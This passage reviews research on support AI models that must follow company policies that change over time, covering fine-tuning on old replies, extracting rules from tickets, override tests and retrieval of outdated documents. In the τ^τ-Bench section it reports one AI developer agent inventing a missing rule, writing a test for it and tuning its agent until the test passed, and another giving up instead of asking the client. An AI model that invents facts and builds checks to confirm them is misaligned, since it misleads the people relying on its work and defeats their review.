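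However, putting rules in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them closely. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, trained specifically to apply rules in its input, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, which had no such training. The models differ in other ways too, so the gap can't all be attributed to training. But DynaGuard had evidently learned to flag certain content whether or not a rule forbade it. A support model could similarly keep refusing late returns after the shop has removed the deadline.

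In training their own guardrail, Li and colleagues gave each example a different list of rules so that the model couldn't memorise a list or its order. They didn't test this measure separately either. It goes further than CARE, where many training examples can share one SOP. A company could imitate it by making up rules. The shoe shop, for example, could write examples with return periods of 10, 21 or 45 days, each with the matching answer, without needing old conversations.

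Keeta could settle much of this by training one model on corrections from the latest SOP and another on the same number of corrections from several versions, then testing both on the current SOP, an old one and one that neither had seen. If mixing works as Jiang and colleagues expect, the second model should do better on the unseen SOP. Their software already generates test cases from any SOP they give it, and they plan to test future models on several versions.

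The result matters because Keeta's SOPs change independently of its training schedule. When the company revises one, the model receives the new text in its input immediately, but its weights stay the same until the next round of training. In the meantime, it has to follow a rule it hasn't been trained on. Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how well it does this, or how long a revision takes to reach a newly tested model.

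### Archives without the old rules

CARE depends on unusually complete records. For each decision, Keeta has the exact input that its AI model received, including the SOP, the tool definitions and the earlier messages. Archives of human operators' conversations usually contain no comparable record.

If a company has kept dated copies of its old rules, it can add the right version to each logged conversation. This would be easy for the shoe shop's general return period, which changed only once. But the dates won't always be enough. Some operators may have kept quoting the old rule for a few weeks, and a customer who bought shoes just before the change may still have had 30 days to return them.

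Adding the wrong version can be worse than adding none. Suppose the shop put today's 14-day rule in all 12,000 inputs, but 9,000 of the replies were "30 days". The model that fits these examples best gives "30 days" a probability of 75%, even when the 14-day rule is in its input. The shop would have trained the model to disregard its instructions, so it could no longer count on correcting the model by supplying the current rule.

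Keeta's screeners leave out a conversation when the log lacks the information they need to judge it. A company with an old archive could do the same whenever it can't tell which rule applied. The shoe shop might drop the months on either side of the change, removing 1,000 of its 12,000 conversations. A company that never kept its old rules would first have to reconstruct them, possibly from the same conversations.

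## Recovering current rules from old tickets and conflicting records

A company can also use its archive without training a model on any of the replies, by having a language model read the old conversations and write down the rules they seem to follow. The support model then receives those rules as input. The invented shoe shop would end up with a document containing the rule "Customers may return shoes within 14 days", which a person could read and correct directly.

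The archive contains "30 days", "14 days" and a return that an operator accepted on day 41, and the program that writes the document has to choose the one that reflects the current rule. Existing systems choose by whether the operator solved the problem, how common a practice is, or whether the answer would suit other customers, but an old rule can pass all of these tests.

### A ticket that became a procedure

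The assistant in *SiriusHelper* serves users of Tencent's big-data platform. When it can't solve a problem, an engineer takes over, and a group of language-model agents later tries to turn the ticket into a standard operating procedure (SOP). A screening agent first discards the ticket if the main problem is unresolved or intermittent, or if the engineer found only a temporary workaround for a known bug.

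The ticket about a field with the wrong type, mentioned earlier, passed this screen. It began when a user got a Java NumberFormatException and couldn't explain it, because none of the fields in the query had dates in the format the error showed. An engineer suggested checking whether a field's type matched the data. After the exchange about renaming the old field and adding a new one, the user reported that everything worked.

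One agent drafted an SOP from this conversation, describing the problem, its root cause, and the steps for investigating and fixing it. Another agent removed side issues and kept only the best-supported cause. The agents repeated this until they had three drafts, and a reviewing agent compared them. All three gave the same root cause in different words (the column's declared type didn't match the stored data), so the SOP passed. If the drafts had conflicted too much, the ticket would have gone to an expert.

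Finally, a curating agent looked for existing SOPs that covered similar symptoms. It found an older one that listed unexpected characters in the data as the cause of the same error. The agent kept both causes as branches of a single SOP so that the next engineer can check which cause applies.

This makes sense for faults, since an error can have two causes and finding the second doesn't make the first false. But a new return period replaces the old one. If the shoe shop used the same procedure, it could end up with one entry that has a 30-day branch and a 14-day branch, and no way to choose between them. The published procedure adds and merges SOPs but has no step for retiring one. Each extracted SOP does record its source ticket, so anyone who suspected it was out of date could trace it.

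The earlier checks wouldn't stop the old rule either. If a customer asked about the return period in month 10, heard "30 days" and said thanks, the operator had solved the problem. Three drafts from that conversation would agree, but this would show only that the agents had read it consistently. A good outcome is also weaker evidence for a policy than for a technical fix. If a failed job runs again, the engineer's explanation was probably right, but a refund on day 41 shows only that the shop paid.

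Outdated SOPs could do particular harm because the assistant gives SOPs priority over other internal documents. On 100 difficult tickets, it found the correct root cause in 73% of cases with the SOPs and 63% without them. But experts wrote some of the SOPs by hand, and the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extracted ones. It also doesn't examine what happens to an SOP after the platform changes.

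### Extracting the usual procedure

Choubey and colleagues, who extract workflows from typical conversations, also used GPT-4o to measure how often operators depart from their instructions. In ABCD, a dataset in which people played customers and operators, operators deviated from at least one step of the written workflow in 28.6% of conversations. They got only 3.9% of the steps wrong, but relying on a single conversation to learn the procedure would still be risky.

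Software finds the typical conversations by converting a summary of each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and selecting those nearest the centre. Before writing the workflow, a model generates questions and answers about it, such as what the operator should do if the return period has passed. This makes the model spell out conditions it might otherwise skip.

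Choubey and colleagues tested the extracted workflow by splitting the true one into every path a customer could take. A complaint about a bill for something the customer never bought has ten paths, depending on factors such as membership level and whether the system shows an error. A simulated customer then followed each path with a simulated agent that used the extracted workflow. The table gives the percentage of paths with the right outcome, averaged over types of request. A model generated the "synthetic" conversations from the same workflows, and only 2.7% of them broke a step.

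| Model | Human conversations, single prompt | Human conversations, with questions | Synthetic conversations, single prompt | Synthetic conversations, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8 | 48.1 | 74.7 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.2 | 52.4 | 91.4 | 89.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 | 56.3 | 51.2 | 88.4 |
| o3-mini | 57.1 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 89.5 |

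An agent with the true workflow reached 96.9%. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The gap between human and synthetic conversations has at least one cause besides operators' deviations. The synthetic set includes conversations for nearly every path, whereas real customers may never have taken some of the rarer ones.

Choosing typical conversations worked better than the alternatives for three of the four models in that comparison. Choosing varied conversations worked worst, apparently because it included more of the operators' mistakes. But typical conversations also leave out legitimate variations, and Choubey and colleagues acknowledge that language models have trouble telling these from deviations.

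For five types of request, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the agent should look up the shipping status in the system, although the real workflow was to ask the customer. The mistake appeared with both human and synthetic conversations, so Choubey and colleagues attribute it to the models' prior knowledge rather than to the operators. A model that extracts rules for a small shop could similarly fill a gap with a rule that is common at other shops.

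### Replies that apply to other customers

*SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to separate general rules from one-off decisions. The system maintains the Skills of Tencent Cloud's support agent, which are sets of text files with knowledge and procedures that the agent loads as needed. It learns from tickets that went to human operators. For each ticket, a model judges whether the operator solved the problem and whether an AI could reuse the answer.

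The model then extracts the facts and marks whether they are "generalizable". Its instructions exclude individual customers' refund or compensation amounts, account details, temporary download links, and repairs that need internal tools.

In one example, a customer had a 200 GB data package that expired on 27 July and asked when a renewal would take effect. The operator explained that renewing would extend the package by a month and that the new 200 GB would arrive on 28 July. The system left out this customer's dates and quota and kept the rule that a new quota arrives at midnight after the old package expires. Before the edit, the agent had told a simulated customer that the new data would arrive at once. Afterwards it gave the right answer. (The file already had a shorter line saying that renewal only extends the package, so a missing rule may not have been the whole problem.)

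This filter should catch "I've credited you $20". It would have more trouble with "You can send them back until day 45", which reads like a rule even if the operator made it up for one customer. The model has to judge from the conversation, and the approval that would mark the answer as an exception may be recorded elsewhere.

The system also treats the operator's reply as the correct answer when it evaluates the agent. If the agent's rule contradicts the operator's, the agent can score at most 59 out of 100, and it needs 60 to pass. An agent that states the policy correctly could therefore fail because the operator got it wrong, and the system might then edit the Skill to match the operator. A person has to confirm the revised Skill before it is used to answer customers, and can catch the error if they know the rule.

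To separate lasting knowledge from case details, a checking model considers whether the information varies with the customer or the ticket. The shoe shop's 30-day rule was the same for every customer and changed only with time, so the model would classify it as lasting knowledge even though it had been superseded.

The system protects such knowledge from deletion so that repeated edits don't damage the Skill. This could make it hard to update a price. Replacing the old figure might count as losing a fact, while keeping both would create a contradiction, which the checks also forbid. The instructions list outdated knowledge among the things to repair, but Yan and colleagues don't show how the system handles a rule that the company has changed.

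The Skills were edited using only older tickets, then tested with simulated customers based on the most recent quarter of the tickets. The share of tasks solved rose from 30.0% to 81.8% over four rounds. This is good evidence that old tickets can help with newer ones. But the test also used the operators' replies as the standard, so a mistake operators made in both periods would count as correct.

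### Common practice and adopted rules

A company adopts a rule when someone with the authority to do so decides how to handle a class of cases. A common practice is just a pattern in what operators do. Rules and practices often coincide, which is why selecting typical conversations worked fairly well on ABCD, where operators worked from instructions that existed before the conversations and did not change during them.

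In a real archive, different rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 of the shoe shop's customers last month asked to return shoes one day after the 14-day limit, and operators accepted 90 of the returns. The shop might have an unwritten rule that allows one extra day. The operators might each have decided to be kind. Or the shop might count the 14 days from delivery rather than purchase, so that those 90 returns weren't late. A customer who is a day late next month is entitled to return the shoes if the shop allows an extra day, and may be entitled to if the count starts at delivery. If operators were only being kind, they will probably accept the return but don't have to.

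Counting more conversations wouldn't settle this. Knowing what happened before and after the decisions would help more. If operators asked a supervisor before accepting the returns, they probably thought of them as exceptions. If a supervisor told operators to apologise for refusing the other ten, accepting such returns was probably the rule. Support archives tend to leave out these exchanges with supervisors.

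A rule that appears in many tickets may also have little independent evidence behind it. Many help desks have macros, prepared replies that operators insert with a click. If a macro contains a mistake, a thousand conversations may repeat one person's error. Operators also copy one another's explanations.

The people who contact support aren't a random sample of customers. Someone who has missed the return deadline has a reason to write that someone who reads the returns page and sends the shoes back on day 5 doesn't. Exceptions can therefore make up a much larger share of the archive than of the shop's returns. Their share can be even larger in a collection like Tencent Cloud's, which contains only cases the AI had to pass to a human.

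A rule that is rarely stated may still be valid. The shop could announce in one email that customers may return a recalled pair at any time, then go months before anyone asks. A system that keeps only common practices would leave this rule out.

How often each answer appears is more useful when combined with dates. If almost every operator wrote "30 days" until month 18 and "14 days" afterwards, someone probably changed the rule. A gradual shift looks more like a change of habit. Telling the two apart takes many conversations about the same question from before and after the change. The latest reply alone is poor evidence of the current rule, because it could be another exception.

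### Building a support agent from a company's records

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI can reconstruct a company's rules from records that may mention each rule only once. A language model with a coding tool receives the files of an invented business and has eight hours to build a customer-service agent. Simulated customers then talk to the agent, which passes a conversation if it tells the customer the right things and leaves the business's database in the right state.

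The benchmark has 53 tasks for an airline, a retailer, a telephone company and a bank. Its 2,868 records include 801 support transcripts, 672 email threads and 563 website screenshots, along with handbooks, chat logs, flowcharts and recorded meetings. To make the records, Shi and colleagues broke each business's policies into single facts, had language models write realistic documents around those facts, and checked that every fact could be recovered. In 20 of the tasks, some rules are missing from the records or the records conflict. In these tasks, the developer can question a simulated client, a manager who knows the right answers.

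Some of the decisions in the records are out of date but aren't labeled as such. The instructions for writing email threads ban phrases such as "this supersedes earlier guidance". Instead, a later thread records a different decision, made for some business reason, and the developer has to work out from the dates and content which decision applies.

The shoe shop's staff might agree on a 30-day return period in a March email thread. In September, other employees might discuss the cost of storing returned shoes and settle on 14 days, without mentioning the March decision. A developer who searches for "30 days" would find the first thread, and nothing in it would show that the return period had later changed.

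Similarly, old flowcharts are not clearly marked as superseded, so the developer has to find a dated email or decision log that names the chart and its replacement. The bank's sample records contain revisions B and C of one chart, and only revision C has rules that the agent needs.

The newest decision may not be in effect yet. In another of the bank's threads, a manager decides in July that one account will have a 1% fee, capped at $2.50, for withdrawals at other banks' cash machines. The fee takes effect with the autumn schedule, so an agent that quoted it in August would be too early. An uncapped 1.5% fee also comes up in the thread, but the bank never adopted it.

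A chat thread from these records shows why counting replies can mislead. An employee credits a customer's account for a wrongly charged fee, tries to add a second credit, and gets an error. One colleague blames a software update. Another thinks the tool resets overnight and suggests telling the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow. Only one of the 40 replies, pinned by an employee, gives the rule, which allows one credit per account in each conversation and then requires a 14-day wait. An operator who followed the earlier advice would have promised the customer a next-day credit that the bank's system wouldn't allow.

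### Reasons for the low scores

The best developer, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations. Agents built by an expert together with a model passed 82.2%. The expert already had the true rules, so this figure shows what an agent can do with the right information. An ordinary engineer who had to find the rules would probably do worse.

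| Business | Tasks | Facts in its policies | Claude Opus 5 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Retailer | 6 | 119 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Telephone company | 6 | 155 | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Bank | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% | 79.8% |

The developers opened fewer than 80 of the about 1,700 files in the bank's largest collection. They ran a few dozen keyword searches and built their agents from the results. These agents passed one of 93 test conversations. One agent told a customer who wanted advice on credit cards that it had no verified list of the bank's cards.

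Much of the gap at the bank probably comes from missing information, because an agent can't repeat an outdated rule if its developer never found any version of it. Other losses came from engineering. Twenty-one builds cost more to run than the client's budget allowed, and ten of them would have scored above zero without the penalty. The telephone company's agent rose from 31% to 67% after the developer received one line of advice on its design.

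None of the published results measures the losses from superseded rules separately. Shi and colleagues don't report how many decisions in the records were out of date, or how often an agent followed one. Old rules could therefore account for a small or a substantial part of the gap of 58 percentage points.

The researchers could test whether outdated decisions cause agents' wrong answers without much extra work, because they know which facts each record contains. They could remove those decisions from one copy of the records, leave them in another, and have the same developer build several agents from each. They could then compare how the agents handle test customers whose cases depend on a changed rule. It would also help to check whether the wrong answers match the old rule, since an agent can get a fee wrong without ever having seen last year's fee.

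### Asking the client

Sometimes the records aren't enough to establish the current rules. In one of the retailer's tasks, the client knows 19 facts that the developer needs. Thirteen are in no document. The documents disagree on the other six, and nothing in them shows which version is current. The client will answer questions about any of the 19 but won't bring them up.

GPT-5.6-sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, asked this client about two details that the records mentioned but didn't specify. It submitted its agent after 18 minutes, apparently without asking about any of the six conflicts. The agent passed all ten of the developer's own tests but only 59.7% of the real ones, compared with 85.8% for the reference.

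Across all tasks with a client, builds averaged 0.16 out of 1 when their developers asked no questions and 0.50 when the developers asked four or more. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, gives figures in its summary, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, for tasks on which the reference agents scored 95 to 100%. On those tasks, builds scored 5% when developers asked no questions, 15% when they asked one, and 25% when they asked two.

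These comparisons don't prove that asking questions caused the improvement, because developers that asked more may have been more careful in general or had easier tasks. Sierra's figures reduce this problem only partly, since a task can be easy for an expert who has the rules but hard for a developer that must find them. Also, only a handful of tasks meet Sierra's condition. Still, when a rule is in no document, a developer can only ask or guess, so asking probably caused at least some of the improvement.

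The developers asked questions only when they noticed a contradiction or a reference to something missing. They could notice that two emails disagreed only if they had read both. A developer that found only the shoe shop's March thread would have no reason to ask whether 30 days was still right.

Developers sometimes noticed that a rule was missing but still failed to recover it. One searched three times for a memo about a minimum deposit, called the gap "inherent to the task", and submitted its agent without the $2,500 figure that the client would have supplied. Another couldn't find a slide deck that the records cited, so it invented the rule. It then wrote a test for the invented rule and adjusted the agent until it passed. Checking that agent's answers against its instructions wouldn't reveal the error, because the instructions would contain the false rule.

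Real companies can be harder to question than the simulated client, who always knows which version is current. Two real managers may disagree, or the person who made the decision may have left. Shi and colleagues also don't test what happens when a rule changes after the developer has delivered the agent.

It is therefore safer to treat extracted rules as proposals. Each one could go to the person responsible for that policy, along with the conversations or emails behind it, their dates, and any conflicting records. T-Tech's editors did something similar when they used Walker's unsupported claims to find missing documents. The shoe shop's returns manager might get this question: "For 18 months, operators quoted a 30-day return period. Since then, they have quoted 14 days. Is 14 days now the rule for all shoes, and from what purchase date does it apply?"

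## Whether a model trained on one policy will follow a changed one

Suppose the returns manager replies that the return period for all shoes is now 14 days. The shoe shop can add this to the support model's prompt the same afternoon. But if the shop has already fine-tuned the model on old replies, the model could take the return period from either the prompt or its training. The shop needs it to use the prompt every time.

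Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiment on this problem in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. Using policy documents rather than conversations, they trained a policy into a model and then told the model that part of the policy had changed.

### Training a policy into the weights

Companies might want to do this because policy documents are long. Liu and colleagues estimate that some already reach 50,000 tokens, all of which the model has to process with every request. Internalising a policy means training the model to behave as if it had read the document when the document isn't in its input. In simplified notation, the aim is

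M(q, P) ≈ M(q, id)

where *M* is the model, *q* the customer's request, *P* the full policy and *id* a short label for it, such as "#P12301". This shortened the input by up to 97.3%.

The team wrote a program that generates artificial policies with matching databases, tools and customer requests. The rules are abstract. For example, a task might require the agent to look up three linked records and submit five values, one of which is the average of a number in the third record and two fixed numbers. The program controls how many tasks a policy has and how deeply its conditions are nested. An attempt succeeds only if every action is correct.

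Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training a model. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples, each with correct reasoning and actions, and with the label in place of the policy text. The second added an earlier training stage. For this stage, a language model sorted the policy's statements into facts, rules of behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions, then wrote practice material for each kind. It wrote mostly paraphrases and questions for the facts, and thousands of invented situations for the conditions. The model being trained first learned from this material mixed with the worked examples, then from the worked examples alone.

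### The override test

In the override test, the prompt names the policy the model has learned and gives new text for the parts that have changed. The model has to recall the unchanged parts and combine them with the new text. In a related substitution test, the prompt contains a complete new policy. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-32B on policies with five tasks and conditions nested three deep. Both trained versions were trained on 30,000 worked examples.

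| Model | Original policy | Part of the policy changed | Whole policy replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training, reads the policy in the prompt | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Practice material, then fine-tuned | 47% | 25% | 5% |

The fine-tuned model followed the original policy about a third of the time, but never succeeded after part of it changed. The practice material helped, but the model's success rate still fell by about half. Giving the model a complete new document worked even less well than announcing the change, so a company can't assume that a longer, more explicit prompt will solve the problem.

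The damage did not show up on a general benchmark of instruction following, where the trained models scored between 42% and 47%, compared with 44% for the original model.

A success rate of zero doesn't prove that the model kept applying the old rules, because a single wrong value counts as a failure and the score doesn't show where that value came from. The results also come from single training runs. When the team left out the invented situations, the override score was 27% instead of 25%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model had memorised the policy less rigidly, but such a small difference could be chance.

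Liu and colleagues trained one model on four policies, each with its own label, and it did about as well on each as a model trained on that policy alone. The shoe shop could similarly label its 30-day and 14-day rules and switch labels when the policy changed. But the four policies weren't successive versions of one document, and the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar names could be worse for near-identical rules. The model would also need training on each new version before that version's label had any effect.

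### Training that leaves room for new rules

An overlapping team (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) got much better results with a different method in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*. Their policies were decision trees in which the right answer depends on the objects in a picture. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on the policy text together with examples, then on worked examples alone. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for correct answers. The model made half of its attempts with the policy in its prompt, which gave it more good answers to learn from.

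The override test kept the policy's name but put new conditions in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for text-only policies and for policies that also contained example images.

| Training | Text policy, original | Text policy, changed | Policy with images, original | Policy with images, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, policy in the prompt | 13.2 | 13.2 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
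| Worked examples | 17.8 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 25.2 |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 41.6 | 74.4 | 37.6 |
| All three stages | 77.8 | 59.4 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the success, since without the first stage the model lost much of its accuracy when the rules changed. The model's ability before training probably matters too. This small model could barely follow the policies in its prompt at first, so it learned how to do such tasks along with the particular rules, and that skill carried over to new rules. Qwen3-32B could already follow its policy about half the time, so it had more existing ability that training could damage.

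Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a sharper contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a model to navigate streets using compass directions, then told it to use commands like "left" and "right". Before training, accuracy with the new commands was 80.8%. It fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning.

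Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model inflexible. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of this inflexibility to training examples that all contain the same instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on a box-pushing puzzle in which the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When prompted to use numbers or letters instead, the model solved none of the puzzles.

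The team then left the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, and the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. Scoring by the old rule helps show whether a model failed because it kept following that rule or for some other reason. In a card game with a changed rule, the Qwen model succeeded 23% of the time by the new rule and only 1% by the old one, so most of its failures did not come from following the old rule.

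Lin and colleagues fixed the puzzle problem by using random words for the four directions in each training example and explaining them in the prompt. Success with unfamiliar commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and success by the old commands fell to zero. Keeta's training on several SOP versions relies on the same idea. However, the examples have to vary widely enough. In the card game, models that had practised with card values up to 10 succeeded about 70% of the time when the new value was 5 or 7, but only about 10% when it was 12. Adding worked reasoning to the varied examples raised the success rate for 12 to 90%.

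### General models without training on the rule

The problem is much smaller for a company that uses a general model without fine-tuning. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models questions such as who directed a certain film, and put a sentence with a different answer in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the prompt 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

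The models followed the prompt less often when the conversation included their own earlier answer before the contradicting sentence. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Well-known facts were harder to override than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the new answer for 84.6% of the subjects people read about least and 53.8% of the most popular.

For a support desk, the risk is therefore higher in a conversation where the model has already told the customer "30 days", even if somebody has since corrected the prompt. It may also be higher for a famous company whose old rules appear all over the web. But this evidence comes from questions about single facts, which the model could answer by copying from the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the prompt and a model's knowledge lowered performance on every type of task that needed knowledge, but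 had little effect on tasks that needed hardly any.

Sometimes a model has learned both the old fact and the new one but still answers with the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined such cases in four open-weight models. Putting a date at the start of the prompt led the models to give the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. This would probably help less with a model fine-tuned on undated conversations, because its training wouldn't have linked the old or new return period to a date.

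### Corrections to an incomplete policy

A model that follows its prompt perfectly will still give wrong answers if the written policy isn't what the company intends. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, call the written version the specified policy and the intended one the required policy. Each either permits or denies an action *a* in a situation *s*, and the gap between them is the set of cases where they disagree:

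Gap = {(s, a) : π_spec(s, a) ≠ π_req(s, a)}

They studied such gaps with τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers talk to an agent that has a written policy. In some of its tasks, the expected answer contradicts that policy. Choi and colleagues treated the expected answer as the company's real intention and found three kinds of gap:

- **Unclear scope.** The airline's insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, but the expected answer also accepts a work conflict.
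- **A missing exception.** The shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version, such as another colour. Customers with a defective item should be able to get an identical one.
- **A false condition.** The airline compensates eligible customers for a delay only if they want to change or cancel the booking. It should compensate them either way.

The team wrote three variants of each of ten affected tasks: a simpler one, one with a different customer or product, and a more complicated one. The agent received them immediately after the original task.

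PolicyBank stores corrections as text without changing the model's weights. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking, and lists when it applies, what the agent must check, who qualifies, what to do, and how the intended rule differs from the written one. After every conversation, a developer marks the result as right or wrong and explains what should have happened. A second model then adds or revises an entry if needed, and the agent can look up the entries in later conversations.

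The table gives success rates on the 30 variants. ReasoningBank is an existing memory system that stores general lessons from past tasks.

| Memory | Gemini 3 Pro, airline | Gemini 3 Pro, shop | Claude Opus 4.5, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 31% | 30% | 47% |
| ReasoningBank | 23% | 64% | 45% | 45% |
| PolicyBank | 74% | 83% | 72% | 78% |

Gemini needed the explanations to do well on the airline variants, reaching 31% with only a right-or-wrong mark and 90% with the exact corrected rule as feedback. One correction about insurance went too far, and the agent allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. A later revision limited the cover to unforeseen reasons.

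Gemini rose from 1% to 90%, while the fine-tuned Qwen model failed the override test completely. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results fit the view that a capable model can follow a clear correction if nobody has trained it on the rule being corrected.

### Intended and improvised exceptions

An operator who replaces a cracked helmet with an identical one and an operator who accepts a return of shoes on day 41 have both departed from the written policy. If the company wants every customer with a defective item to get the same treatment, the replacement follows a real but unwritten policy, and a support model should repeat it. The day-41 return is an improvised commitment because the company hasn't decided to accept other late returns, so the model should not repeat it.

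A transcript may show no difference between them. PolicyBank depends on a trusted developer who knows what the company intends. If the shoe shop used its operators' replies as feedback instead, the system could record "accept late returns after a stay in hospital" as a missing exception and offer it to everyone. (At least the shop could find that entry and delete it.)

Other people who audited τ-bench considered the answers that contradicted the policy to be mistakes and changed them to match it, whereas Choi and colleagues changed the policy to match the answers. They also describe the intended insurance rule in two ways, once as covering legitimate unforeseen circumstances and once as covering any reason the customer gives. Nobody can settle which rule was intended because the airline is invented, but a real company can ask the person responsible for its policy.

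### Testing for the old rule

A clear and correct policy in the prompt will usually be enough for a capable general model that has never learned the company's old rule. If the model was fine-tuned under one fixed policy, the company shouldn't rely on the prompt without testing it. Training with varied rules, or with a method like that of Wang and colleagues, makes the model more likely to follow a changed policy but doesn't guarantee that it will. The fine-tuning experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how the strongest current models would behave after similar training.

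Learning from policy documents also differs from learning from transcripts. Liu and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples that all followed one policy, spelled out the reasoning and shared a label. A support archive contains exceptions, mistakes and replies written after the policy changed, and operators rarely explain the rule they are applying. This inconsistency could make the old rule easier to override. But the rule could also be harder to override, because an ordinary customer question is enough to trigger the old answer without any policy label. No experiment described here shows which effect is stronger.

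The shoe shop could test its own model by putting the 14-day rule in the prompt, asking 1,000 questions about returns, and scoring each answer by both the new rule and the old one, as Lin and colleagues did. Suppose the fine-tuned model applies the old 30-day rule in 60 answers and the same model before fine-tuning applies it in 5. The difference, 5.5 percentage points, estimates how much the training on old replies interferes with the prompt.

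Some questions should require the model to apply the rule rather than repeat it. For example, a customer who bought boots on 3 May and wants to return them on 25 May qualifies under the old rule but not the new one. In other test conversations, the model should already have answered "30 days", because earlier answers made even the general models less likely to accept a correction. The shop should also test the invented 21-day rule suggested earlier, because a model could get "14 days" right from memory.

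## What outdated retrieved documents do to answers

The shoe shop can keep its one returns rule in the support model's prompt permanently, but a company with hundreds of rules will usually have software search for the relevant ones each time a customer asks something. This retrieval grounding seems to solve the problem of outdated training data, because once the company replaces a document, the next answer can draw on the new rule. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that LinkedIn's support desk uses retrieval instead of fine-tuning because its support knowledge changes too quickly for retraining. Each time LinkedIn refreshes its knowledge base, the software limits searches to the newest snapshot and keeps the older ones in storage.

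That keeps out old copies of an article, but it doesn't help with an article that nobody has updated. The team's hallucination measure wouldn't detect this problem either, because it compares answers only with the retrieved text. In a simulation with 100 support interactions, fewer than 0.1% of the full system's answers contained a claim the retrieved articles didn't support, compared with about 5% to 6% for simpler retrieval systems.

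The risk grows when the store holds old tickets next to current policy pages, because the search then has to choose between them.

### Why an old ticket can outrank the current rule

Suppose a shoe shop customer writes, "Can I still send these boots back? Got them three weeks ago." The current policy page reads, "Merchandise is eligible for return within 14 calendar days of delivery." An old ticket stored alongside it contains the question "Can I send my boots back? I got them three weeks ago" and the answer "Yes, you have 30 days." The ticket contains nearly all of the customer's words, compared with almost none in the policy page.

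Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, measured how a question's wording affects searches for rules on US public benefits. Sapru wrote 25 questions in both official language and ordinary words, such as "my heat is about to get shut off". A standard keyword search ranked the right rule first for 84% of the official versions and 16% of the ordinary ones. The official versions shared 63% of their content words with the right rule, while the ordinary versions shared 11%. The collection contained no support tickets, so the study shows only why a current rule may rank low. Old tickets would probably rank high, because past customers used the same ordinary words as today's customers.

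Many newer systems use embeddings to search by meaning, which should help with synonyms. But *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes a literal bias in these systems, which ranks exact word matches above paraphrases, and a brevity bias, which ranks short documents above longer ones with the same evidence. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that such signals often affect ranking more than whether a passage contains the answer. A two-line ticket benefits from both biases. Searching by meaning also does little to distinguish two versions of the same rule. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a company changes a policy from 30 days to 60, and both versions are almost equally similar to the customer's question.

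Some systems favour tickets on purpose. *FRAGATA* indexes the supercomputing centre's tickets together with its documentation, and for short queries it lowers the scores of everything that isn't a ticket. This suits its users, support staff looking for a similar incident, who can open the original ticket and filter the results by date. A support model that answered customers from the same ranking would often start with an old case.

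A document that ends a rule can also be hard to find because it shares few words with the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The best match is the original warning, which uses the same words as the question and lists no fix. The release note with the fix came two months later and used different words, so it ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents.

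Bacellar's remedy first finds the documents that match the question, then looks for later documents on the same subject that override them. A search counts as successful if it supports the right answer and any overridden document it returns comes with a later one that overrides it. The success rate rose from 27% to 98% for security warnings, from 17% to 93% for overruled US Supreme Court decisions, and from 6% to 77% for drug records. On questions where a patch existed, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered that there was none 39% of the time with ordinary search and 16% of the time with the two-stage search.

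The second stage works only if the software can match documents on the same subject. This is easy for security flaws, which have identification numbers. Bacellar attributes the remaining failures on the drug records to questions whose subject isn't clear enough. Support tickets would often have the same problem, since a customer asking about boots doesn't mention which returns policy applies.

### How often searches return old text, and what it costs

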